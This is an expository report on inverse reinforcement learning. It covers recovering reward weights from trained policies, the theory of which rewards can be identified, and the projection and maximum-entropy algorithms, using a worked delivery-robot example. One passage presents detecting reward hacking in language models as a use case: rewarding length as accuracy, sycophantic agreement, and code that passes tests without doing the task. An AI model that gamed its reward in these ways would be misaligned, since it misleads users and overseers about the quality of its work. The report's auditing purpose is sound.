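# Inverse reinforcement learning for recovering reward weights from learned policies

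## What it means to recover reward weights from a trained policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a numerical reward and an algorithm searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The agent in the inverse problem is usually a person, such as someone driving a car or guiding a robot arm. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can also be an existing control program. If that program was trained by reinforcement learning, somebody chose the numbers in its reward, and the task is to recover those numbers from the program's behaviour.

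### From weights to a policy

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position on a map, and picks an action. The environment then moves it to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward, a number that depends on the state and the action. The agent picks actions according to a policy, written π, which gives the probability of each available action in every state.

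Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 three steps ahead counts as about 0.73. The value of a policy is the average discounted total reward it collects, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value.

A designer seldom cares about one thing only. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take highway driving as their example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and trades all of these off against each other. They write such a reward as a weighted sum:

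R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each φᵢ is a feature, a measurable quantity of the state s, such as whether the car has just hit another car. The designer multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ. Once the designer has chosen the features, the weights determine the rest of the reward function.

This form has a useful consequence. The weights do not change over time, so they come out of the sum:

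value of π = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average. The formula for the policy's value, w · μ(π), separates the designer's contribution, w, from the agent's, μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every choice of weights, even if they choose different actions along the way.

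The running example is a delivery robot that receives a penalty of 1 for each step and w for each puddle it drives through. The direct route has 4 steps and 2 puddles, and the detour has 7 steps and no puddles. The trip is short, so we can ignore discounting (γ = 1), and the feature expectations are the step and puddle counts, (4, 2) for the direct route and (7, 0) for the detour. The designer set w = 10, which gives a total penalty of 4 + 2 × 10 = 24 for the direct route and 7 for the detour, so the trained robot takes the detour.

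### The road back

Now suppose an observer has the map, knows that the reward counts steps and puddles and that each step carries a penalty of 1, and sees the robot take the detour. Inferring the penalty for a puddle from this information is a small example of inverse reinforcement learning. In general, the observer knows the whole decision process except the reward, has either the full policy or a sample of its trajectories, and looks for weights that account for the agent's behavior. This report calls the designer's numbers the original weights and the observer's estimate the recovered weights. The trained agent under study is the original policy, which researchers often call the expert, a term left over from work with human demonstrators.

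*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. Two assume that the observer knows the entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell wanted machines to learn skills by watching an expert, which they called apprenticeship learning, and they wanted to find out what reward a natural system optimises. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples of such systems.

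Abbeel and Ng argue for recovering the reward rather than just copying the behaviour, because the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes the reward to be "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the reward is more transferable. A slight change in the environment, for instance in how noisy its transitions are, can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies. The robot's recorded list of turns is of little use once roadworks close the detour, but the penalty for a puddle would still help it choose among the remaining routes.

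### The chain and its three comparisons

Recovering weights from a trained agent involves a chain of five things, each of which comes out of the one before.

| Stage | In the robot's case |
| --- | --- |
| What the designer wants | Prompt deliveries by a robot that stays dry, say |
| The original weights | 1 per step, 10 per puddle |
| The original policy | Takes the detour |
| The recovered weights | 1 per step, and an estimate of the puddle price |
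| The retrained policy | A second robot, trained on the estimated price |

Every step in the table can introduce errors. The written weights may not match the intention, and training may not reach the best policy for those weights. Many different rewards fit the same policy, so the estimate may be wrong even when the observations are perfect. The second training run then adds its own errors. Someone who sees only the first and last steps cannot tell where an error arose. This is the main reason researchers run experiments with a ground-truth reward, which they know because they trained the agent on it.

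Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, carried out nearly the whole process on a language model. They used a toxicity classifier, which scores how offensive a text is, as the ground-truth reward to train the model towards cleaner language. They then inferred a reward from the trained model's outputs. Finally, they trained the baseline policy, the model as it was before this training, on the inferred reward and compared the result with a run trained on the classifier itself.

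There are three places along such a chain where one can put two things side by side.

One can compare the recovered weights with the original ones. For the robot, this means comparing the recovered puddle weight with the original 10. This is the most direct comparison, but it requires both rewards to use the same features and the same unit, and often they don't. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, also trained language models against a toxicity classifier. The classifier is a neural network, while the reward they recovered is a weighted sum over the language model's internal representation of a text, so there are no original reward weights to compare with the recovered ones.

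One way to compare two rewards is to score the same outcomes with both and check whether the scores agree. The usual summary is a correlation or a rank statistic such as Kendall's tau, which measures how often two sets of scores put a pair of outcomes in the same order. This works for rewards of any form, but the result depends heavily on which outcomes one picks. If every test route is dry, two robots' rewards will agree perfectly no matter how much each one penalizes puddles.

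The remaining option, the round-trip test, is to train a new agent on the recovered reward and check whether it behaves like the original. In the robot example, this means checking which way the second robot goes. For a language model, one can count how often the retrained model's answers beat the original's, with a win rate of 50% being a draw. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports both a correlation between reward scores and a win rate of this kind. Reporting them separately is right, because neither can substitute for the other.

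Agreement carries over in one direction only. If two rewards have the same weights on the same features, they give the same scores, and if they give the same scores everywhere, the same policies are best under both. Going the other way fails, and Abbeel and Ng's own guarantee makes it plain why. Let π be the original policy and π′ the retrained one, and suppose that their feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of each other. Then for any weight vector w of length at most 1,

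|w·μ(π′) − w·μ(π)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π′) − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε

So the new policy does almost as well as the original under the true weights, whatever they are, and nobody has to find them. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the underlying reward correctly. That doesn't matter for their purpose, which was to copy a skill, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants the weights themselves. Bou and colleagues treat a retrained model that behaves like the ground-truth run as strong evidence that they have recovered the true training objective. The inequality is a reason to be more careful, because matching behaviour shows only that the recovered reward is good enough to train on in the situations tested, not how close it is to the original.

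### Why a trained agent is a special subject

AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a reward from a policy requires an assumption about how the two are related. With a human demonstrator, that assumption is largely a guess, because people make mistakes and may not be optimising any reward that can be written down. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that the "true" reward behind someone's driving is perhaps personal happiness, which nobody knows how to express as a function of the state of the road. They also admit that, although they drive competently, they could not confidently specify a reward for driving well.

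A trained agent is easier to study than a person for several reasons, the most important being that its true reward weights can be known. They are stored in a configuration file or, if a neural network supplied the reward, can be preserved by saving a copy of the network. Researchers can then measure the error in an estimate. A study of human drivers has no known weights to compare against and must rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the inferred reward predicts the next trip.

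An experimenter can also sample the agent at will. Abbeel and Ng prove how many observed trajectories are enough for their method to come within ε of the original policy's value with probability 1 − δ, when there are k features:

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

With two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to roughly 175,000 trajectories. That number is guaranteed to be sufficient, and real tasks may need far fewer. Even a small fraction of it would be hard to collect from a human driver, but a simulated robot can generate that many with some computing time. The experimenter can also choose the starting points, including ones in front of puddles that the robot would never reach on its usual route.

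Finally, the experimenter can train an agent again from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person. The round-trip test depends on this because it needs a second agent with the same starting point and training procedure, so that only the reward is deliberately changed. For language models, the baseline policy is also often still available. Joselowitz and colleagues, Bou and colleagues, and Beigi and colleagues all sample responses from both the baseline and the trained model and look for a reward that explains the difference.

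Only whoever ran the training has all these advantages. An outsider studying a finished model may only be able to sample from it. Beigi and colleagues design their method for such an outsider, who can draw responses from the trained model and its baseline but has neither the reward nor the training logs. Across this subject, the people who most need to recover a reward cannot check the answer, so they have to rely on how well the method did in experiments where researchers could check it.

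### Reasons for doing it

Recovering reward weights is useful because often nobody, including the designer, has them in a usable form. Companies commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score highly with that network. Nobody can read the reward weights directly from such a large network. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes this opacity as a key limitation of current training that harms both safety and interpretability, and suggests inverse reinforcement learning as a way to analyse such systems. Bou and colleagues offer their method to auditors, safety teams and regulators who want to verify what a model is optimising. The method infers a distribution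 over possible rewards, so an auditor can see how uncertain the answer is.

Recovered weights can also explain an agent's behaviour by summarising a long record of it in a few numbers. For example, they might show that a robot avoids puddles because entering one reduces its reward as much as taking a certain number of steps. Joselowitz and colleagues chose a linear reward for this reason, arguing that the sign and size of each weight can show what a model promotes or suppresses. This works only to the extent that the features are meaningful, as "number of puddles" is. In their language-model experiments, the features are coordinates of the model's internal representation, so a reader learns little from a large weight on one of them.

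The third use is to detect reward hacking. A designer's reward is a proxy for what the designer wanted, so an agent can score well on it in ways the designer did not want. Beigi and colleagues list examples from language models, such as length being rewarded as if it were accuracy, agreement with the user being rewarded as if it were helpfulness, and code that passes the tests without doing the task. If a recovered reward gives longer answers higher scores, an investigator can check whether the model is exploiting length. To get features that a person can inspect, Beigi and colleagues break the recovered reward down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity with only a few active features at a time. They accept that several rewards could have produced the same model, and say they need only one that faithfully explains how training changed the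 model's behaviour, not the exact one used in training.

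## Theory: how much of the reward a policy can reveal

Theory can describe the whole set of rewards that fit a policy, and it can identify the extra facts that make the set smaller.

### The set of rewards that fit

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterise all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The derivation is short. Suppose that there are finitely many states and that the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. Let P_π be the table of probabilities with which the agent moves between states when it follows π. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

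V = R + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

Now let the agent deviate once, taking action a and then going back to π. It collects the same reward in the current state either way, and only the next state differs. If P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, the deviation does not pay as long as P_πV is at least as large as P_aV. A policy that no single deviation can improve is optimal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard algorithm, policy iteration, that stops at exactly this point. Substituting V gives the condition:

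(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a, in every state

These inequalities are linear in R, so any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as is the sum of two solutions. The all-zero reward always satisfies them because every policy then earns nothing. Strict inequalities would exclude the zero reward but still allow arbitrarily small positive multiples of any reward that satisfies them. Ng and Russell therefore add a heuristic that picks the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. The heuristic selects one solution but provides no evidence that the designer used it.

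When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the condition becomes w·μ(π) ≥ w·μ(π′) for every other policy π′, so each alternative policy puts one inequality on the weights.

### Changes that leave the policy as it was

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the optimal policy. Neither does adding a constant to the reward at every step, provided that all courses of action last equally long. This condition matters for the delivery robot, whose trip ends when it arrives. Suppose a puddle carries a penalty of only 1. The direct route then costs 6 and the detour 7, so the robot drives straight through. If the designer adds a reward of 2 per step, each step earns 1 instead of costing 1. The direct route then earns 4 − 2 = 2 and the detour 7, so the robot takes the detour.

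Potential shaping gives a much larger family of changes. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for the states where a task ends, and add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the terms cancel in pairs because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it, after discounting. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. With γ = 1, for example, the designer could add 5 to the robot's reward for entering a certain dry square on the detour and subtract 5 for leaving it. The total for each route would stay the same, although someone reading the reward might think that the square mattered a great deal.

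Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust warn that shaped rewards can produce different behaviour once the environment changes. Both statements are correct because they concern rewards written in different forms. The first concerns rewards that depend on the state the agent actually reaches, so the bonus and the charge always come together. The second concerns rewards that depend only on the state and the action, with the bonus averaged over the places where that action used to lead. If roadworks divert the turn that led to the dry square, the robot still collects the bonus for turning, but it never enters the square and so never incurs the charge.

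Skalse and colleagues add another invariance for rewards of the first form. One can raise the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lower it for another, as long as the average stays the same. Transitions that never happen can have any reward.

A fixed short list of features removes most of this freedom. If the only features are the numbers of steps and puddles, no choice of weights can single out one dry square. Some freedom can remain, though. For example, adding 2 to the penalty for a step and 3 to the penalty for a puddle raises the total penalty of both of the robot's routes by 14. The gap between the routes stays the same, so an observer cannot detect the change from the robot's choices on this map. The observer could detect it by knowing that the penalty for a step is 1, or by seeing the robot choose on a second map with a different trade-off between steps and puddles.

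### The delivery robot, solved

The observer knows the step penalty and sees the robot take the detour. The detour has the lower total penalty if 7 < 4 + 2w, so the observer can conclude only that w exceeds 1.5. Suppose the observer settles on w = 2. A second robot trained with that weight would incur a total penalty of 8 on the direct route and 7 on the detour, so it takes the detour. The estimate therefore passes the round-trip test even though the true weight is 10.

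If both robots are trained in a world where avoiding one puddle takes 8 extra steps, the robot with the original reward goes around it, because 8 is less than the puddle penalty of 10. The robot with the recovered reward drives through, because its puddle penalty is only 2.

If the observer had also seen the original robot go round the puddle in this world, the lower bound on w would have risen from 1.5 to 8. If the robot then drove through the puddle on another map, where going round takes 12 extra steps, w would have to lie between 8 and 12. An observer who can choose the maps can keep narrowing the interval, and maps with several puddles allow thresholds that are not whole numbers.

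Random choices provide information of a different kind. Suppose that the log-odds of the detour equal the cost difference divided by a temperature T:

log-odds of the detour = (4 + 2w − 7)/T = (2w − 3)/T

At T = 1, the log-odds of taking the detour are 2w − 3. If the robot takes the detour on 73.1% of its trips, the log-odds are 1, so w = 2. The robot's occasional trips through the puddles show how close the two options are, which we couldn't learn from a robot that always took the detour.

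This works well only if the options are close. At w = 10 and T = 1 the log-odds are 17, and the robot takes the direct route about once in 24 million trips. The weight is still technically identifiable, but observing enough trips to estimate it is impractical. Reading the action probabilities directly from the policy works better, at least if they are accurate for such rare actions.

If the observer does not know the temperature, a detour rate of 73% only implies that w = (3 + T)/2. A weight of 2 at temperature 1 fits, and so does a weight of 10 at temperature 17. The second map tells them apart:

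| Explanation | Takes the detour on the first map | Goes round the puddle when that takes 8 extra steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w = 2, T = 1 | 73% | 0.25% |
| w = 10, T = 17 | 73% | 53% |

Two maps are enough here because the step penalty is fixed at 1. If the observer also had to estimate the step penalty, no number of maps would be enough, because doubling both penalties and the temperature would leave every probability the same.

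### The same problem in control theory

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem back to the control theorist Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing optimal control. In the simplest case, a single quantity x, such as a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, changes at the rate x′ = ax + bu, where the controller chooses u, the steering. The cost at each moment is qx² + ru², so q weights distance from the centre and r weights steering.

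The best rule has the form u = −kx, where k is the gain. To find it, write the remaining cost from position x as px². At the optimum, the smallest possible value of

qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + bu)

over all u must be zero. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives k = bp/r. Putting this back gives q + 2ap − b²p²/r = 0, and replacing p by rk/b leaves

q/r = k² − 2ak/b

An observer who measures the gain perfectly learns only the ratio of the two weights. With a = b = 1, a gain of 3 means q/r = 3, so the weights could be q = 3 and r = 1, or q = 300 and r = 100.

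A gain of 1.5 stabilises the system, since x then shrinks at the rate x′ = −0.5x, but the formula gives q/r = −0.75. Ordinary costs, with q at least zero and r positive, only produce gains of 2 or more in this system. A controller can therefore look sensible even though no cost in the assumed family explains it.

One response is to allow negative weights. The cost −0.75x² + u² does have 1.5 as its best gain if the controller must bring x back to zero. Without that requirement, the rule u = −0.5x would let x grow forever and push the cost towards minus infinity. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (Cao, Li and Wang, 2026) uses weights of this kind for large populations of cooperating agents, under conditions that rule out such runaway solutions. In one simulation, the original weights were −1 and 1 on the two state coordinates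 and 1 on control. With the control weight set to 0.8, the learner still arrived at gains of 2.2738 and 2.4130, against the original 2.2744 and 2.4139.

Fixing the control weight in advance plays the same role as fixing the robot's step penalty, and it also avoids trivial solutions. Cao, Li and Wang prove that other weights can produce the same gains, and they describe the family of such weights. I would not rely on their second example, which reports nearly identical gains from recovered state weights of about 56 and 19, where the originals were 3 and 2. Putting the reported solution matrix into the paper's own formula gives a first gain of about 0.04, but the reported gain is 8.45. The proof does not depend on this example.

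### What a random policy adds

The sharpest results concern entropy-regularised agents. Such an agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices spread out, and the size of the bonus, λ, acts as the temperature. If f(s,a) is the reward and V the value function with the bonus included, the agent's best policy satisfies

λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

where E averages over the possible next states. An observer who has the policy knows the left-hand side, but both f and V on the right are unknown. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that V could be anything. Take any function v of the states, and the reward

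f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

makes π the best policy and v its value function. No other rewards fit. Counting gives the same answer: with n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, while the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a|s). Rawat and Rust point out, for λ = 1, that this reward fits the behaviour perfectly but differs from the true reward. It would pass a round-trip test in the original environment, even though it is only the policy rewritten as a reward.

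Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also tested this numerically. They generated random rewards and transition probabilities for a world with 10 states and 5 actions and computed the best policy for γ = 0.95. They fitted a reward to the complete policy, so there was no sampling error, with the transition probabilities known and from six random starting points. The fitted reward produced a policy within the order of 10⁻⁴ of the original, but the reward itself was wrong.

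Adding a second policy, optimal for the same reward at γ = 0.25, and fitting both policies together recovered the reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about ten times smaller than before. Both agents have the same immediate reward but weight the future differently, so comparing their policies separates immediate reward from future value. A second environment can also make this separation possible. The theorem requires the two problems to differ in a way that determines the value function, which they usually do if the actions affect the transitions in sufficiently varied ways. In the one-dimensional linear-quadratic version, a second discount factor is always enough. Two nearly identical environments would make the calculation very sensitive to small errors in the estimated policies.

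The theorem is harder to apply to trained agents because, unlike a person, a fixed policy does not re-optimise when its environment changes. Someone has to train a second agent on the same hidden reward, or the original training must already have covered both environments. A developer can arrange this, but an auditor with one finished model may not be able to.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can replace the second agent. If the reward depends only on the state, one policy is sometimes enough to recover it up to a constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that this can fail when the states fall into two groups that the agent visits alternately. Adding c to every reward in the first group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the second then leaves the policy unchanged, because the changes cancel. For deterministic transitions, they show that the reward is recoverable if and only if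 chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state.

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, meaning sequences of decisions such as when to replace a machine, often assume instead that they know the reward of one action, the anchor, in every state. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and colleagues' study of serialised fiction, in which the anchor is to stop reading, with a reward of zero. Applying the formula for f to the anchor action gives one equation per state for the n unknown values v(s). For γ below 1, these equations have exactly one solution, which determines every other reward.

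Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If the anchors are all wrong by the same amount, the recovered rewards are off by a constant, which is harmless. If the errors vary from state to state, the recovered reward still reproduces the policy perfectly, but it is wrong and can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. The assumption may be easier to satisfy for trained agents, because a designer will often remember that doing nothing earned exactly zero even when the rest of the reward is lost.

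### Which ambiguity matters

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Under Skalse and colleagues' criterion, the data suffice for a purpose if all rewards that fit the data give the same result for it. To send a robot across the original map, any w above 1.5 works. For the map where going round takes 8 extra steps, w must exceed 8. To recover the value the designer chose, w must be exactly 10.

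They also prove that any two rewards that lead to the same policy also lead to the same value of anything computed from that policy. An algorithm therefore needs another assumption or another kind of data to tell the rewards apart. However, Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some predictions about changed environments are the same for every reward that fits, so these predictions hold even though the reward remains unknown.

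### A wrong model of the agent

So far the observer has known how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) list three usual assumptions about this. The agent may be optimal, or it may be Boltzmann-rational, choosing an action more often the higher its value would be if the agent acted optimally afterwards. It may also maximise causal entropy, which is the entropy-regularised case above, where the agent's values allow for its own future randomness. They study how far the inferred reward ends up from the true one when the assumption is false, especially under small changes to the observed policy and wrong parameters in the model.

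In the robot example, a small change in the policy can greatly change the estimate. Suppose w = 10 and T = 1, and imperfect training makes the robot choose the direct route once in 1,000 trips instead of once in 24 million. That changes the policy by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the log-odds fall from 17 to 6.9, and the observer's estimate of w drops from 10 to 4.95. Rare actions strongly influence the estimate, and they are also the actions that training has had the fewest chances to correct.

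Assuming the wrong parameters can do similar damage. Treating behaviour generated at temperature 17 as if it came from temperature 1 turned a weight of 10 into 2. A wrong discount factor distorts the weights on delayed rewards. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and x three steps later. Then x = 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, but an observer who assumes γ = 0.99 will calculate 1.03.

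In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate look for the exact conditions under which each behavioural model tolerates errors. They contrast this with work on narrower mistakes, such as a wrong idea of the agent's options. An observer who doesn't know that the direct route was closed, for example, may wrongly treat a detour as evidence about puddles. Other researchers try to reduce the errors, either by adding detail to the model by hand or by learning the model from data. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever completely eliminate misspecification in models of human behaviour. With a trained agent, the observer may at least have the training code, but the code describes what the algorithm aims for, and a real run can fall short of that.

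### Can behaviour separate reward from irrationality?

Suppose now that the observer knows nothing about how the agent plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π. The paper proves that every reward fits every policy for some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

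The robot's detour then has some odd explanations. Its reward might be zero everywhere, with a planner that happens to produce detours. It might earn 1 for each action it actually takes, with a planner that looks only one step ahead. Or it might earn 1 for every step and 10 for every puddle, with a planner that picks the worst route available and earns 7 instead of a possible 24. Observing the robot on more maps does not help, since each of these explanations extends to any number of maps. For any policy someone adopts to serve the unknown reward, there is a reward under which the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

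Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that choosing the simplest planner and reward that fit a policy does not identify the true reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits can generate the policy with a few extra lines of code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are nearly that simple, because a short program can build them directly from the policy. A realistic account of a person, with actual goals and particular biases, has to contain more information than the degenerate pairs do. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the opposite of the true reward is about as simple as the true reward.

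They concede that the argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest description, but only if one already knew the right pair, so I think this objection is weak.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that do not follow from observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share such assumptions. They also mention recent work that tries learning the planner from cases where the reward is known, and assuming that the agent is close to noisily rational.

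Learning the planner from known cases is much easier with machines than with people, because anyone who has the training code can train a hundred agents on a hundred known rewards and see what policies result. They would notice immediately if the planner picked the worst route. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about behaviour alone, because the training code and the hundred agents are additional evidence. The method also assumes that the agent under study was produced by the same training process.

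## How the weights are computed from a policy

Many weight vectors usually fit the same policy, so any program that returns a single one needs a rule for choosing it. The main methods differ in that rule, in what information about the agent they require, and in how often they solve the forward problem of finding the best policy for a given reward. This problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, and solving it usually takes most of the computing time.

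### Maximum margin and projection

The method of Abbeel and Ng needs the original policy's feature expectations, which an observer can estimate from sampled trajectories, and some way of solving the forward problem. It makes no other use of the agent's individual actions. The loop runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the original policy beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
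3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise train an agent on these weights, add its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation as in a support vector machine, which separates two sets of points with the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which computes the weights by subtraction as μ_E − μ̄, where μ_E is the original policy's feature expectations. On the first pass, μ̄ is the starting policy's feature expectations. On later passes, it is the point closest to μ_E on the line through the previous μ̄ and the newest policy's feature expectations.

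We can work this through for the delivery robot, counting features as (steps, puddles) without discounting. The original policy takes the detour, so μ_E = (7, 0). Suppose the loop starts from a policy that takes the direct route, (4, 2). The first weights are then

w = (7, 0) − (4, 2) = (3, −2)

A robot trained on these weights gets a reward of 3 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 8 on the direct route and 3 × 7 = 21 on the detour, so it takes the detour. Its feature expectations equal the original's, so the next difference is (0, 0) and the loop ends after one training run. The method has fully succeeded by its own standard. Yet the recovered reward gives the robot +3 for every step, while the designer's gave it −1. The detour is both longer and drier than the direct route, and the observations are not enough to determine which difference made it preferable.

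If the map also has a third route, with 12 steps and no puddles, that route has a reward of 36 under the weights (3, −2), so the newly trained robot takes it and the loop continues. The point closest to (7, 0) on the line through (4, 2) and (12, 0) is about (7.29, 1.18). Subtracting this point from (7, 0) gives weights of about (−0.29, −1.18). The weight on steps is now negative, as it should be, and a puddle lowers the reward as much as 4 steps do. A robot trained on these weights takes the detour, which ends the loop.

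The 4 is the puddle penalty at which the two rejected routes have the same total penalty, since 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. It depends on which alternatives the loop happened to find and is largely unrelated to the designer's 10.

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of passes of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

where k is the number of features. The proof shows that each pass shrinks the remaining distance to μ_E by at least a fixed factor for as long as that distance exceeds ε. With two features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to about 106,000, leaving aside a constant factor. This is a worst case, and Abbeel and Ng ran their own driving experiments for only 30 passes.

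The loop returns every policy it has found. The designer can inspect them and choose one, or compute a mixture whose feature expectations lie within ε of the original policy's. To follow a mixture, an agent picks one policy at random at the start of each trip and follows it throughout. The performance guarantee holds for this mixture. If the feature list is incomplete, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss.

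The weights have no such guarantee. Each pass produces a different weight vector, so someone who wants the weights must choose which pass to take them from.

In the driving experiments, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car in five styles for two minutes each. The computed weight on collisions was +0.234 for the style that hit as many cars as possible and −0.077 for the style that avoided them. The signs are sensible, but there were no true weights to compare the sizes with.

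### Maximum entropy

Matching feature expectations leaves the policy open as well as the reward, because different mixtures of routes can have the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle this by choosing the distribution over whole paths that matches the observed averages and is otherwise as random as possible. In a world without random transitions, this distribution is

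P(path) = exp(θ·f_path) / Z(θ)

Here f_path holds the feature totals along the path, θ holds the weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times as likely. This assumes a temperature of 1. If the agent's real temperature is different, the recovered weights are its true weights divided by that temperature.

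The recovered weights are those that make the observed paths most probable. If f̃ is the average of the observed feature totals, the average log-likelihood per path is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the average feature totals that the model itself predicts, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − E_θ[f]

This is the original policy's feature expectations minus the model's. If the model drives through more puddles than the original robot did, the algorithm increases the penalty for puddles and tries again. At the best weights, the two sets of feature expectations are equal, and the model then has the same performance guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's method, whatever the true weights are.

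The robot that chooses the detour on 73.1% of its trips drives through an average of 0.54 puddles per trip. With the step penalty fixed at 1 and a starting puddle penalty of 1, the model predicts that the robot takes the detour on only 26.9% of trips and drives through an average of 1.46 puddles. The difference is 0.92 puddles, so a gradient step of size 1 raises the puddle penalty to 1.92. The next step raises it to 1.99, and the search converges to 2, which is the correct penalty if the temperature is 1.

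If the robot always takes the detour, the estimated puddle penalty never settles. The robot drives through no puddles, but the model always predicts slightly more than none, so the penalty keeps rising. It is about 5.6 after 1,000 gradient steps and about 9.1 after a million, and it would pass the designer's value of 10 after about six million. The estimate therefore depends on when someone stops the program, or on an added term that discourages large weights. Ziebart and colleagues use an optimiser that has a similar effect to such a term. The problem matters for trained agents because developers often run them with all randomness switched off.

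With only two routes, the maximum entropy rule also gives steps the wrong sign if the observer doesn't know the step penalty and starts both weights at zero. The gradient is always a multiple of (7, 0) − (4, 2) = (3, −2), the same direction as in the projection method. For the robot that takes the detour 73.1% of the time, the search ends at about (0.23, −0.15), which again rewards the robot for walking. Adding the 12-step route helps here too. If the robot always takes the detour with all three routes open, the first gradient is about (−0.67, −0.67), so both weights start out with the correct sign.

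Computing the model's feature expectations takes the most computation, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by using two passes over the map. The backward pass starts at the end of the task and adds up the exponentiated rewards of everything that can follow each action, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The forward pass starts at the initial state and uses these probabilities to calculate how often the model visits each state. Multiplying each state's visits by its features and summing over all states gives E_θ[f]. Both passes are repeated for each gradient step.

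In a deterministic world, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, so following the gradient leads to the best weights. With random transitions, finding the exact distribution generally requires too much computation, so Ziebart and colleagues assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The later causal entropy model does not make this assumption.

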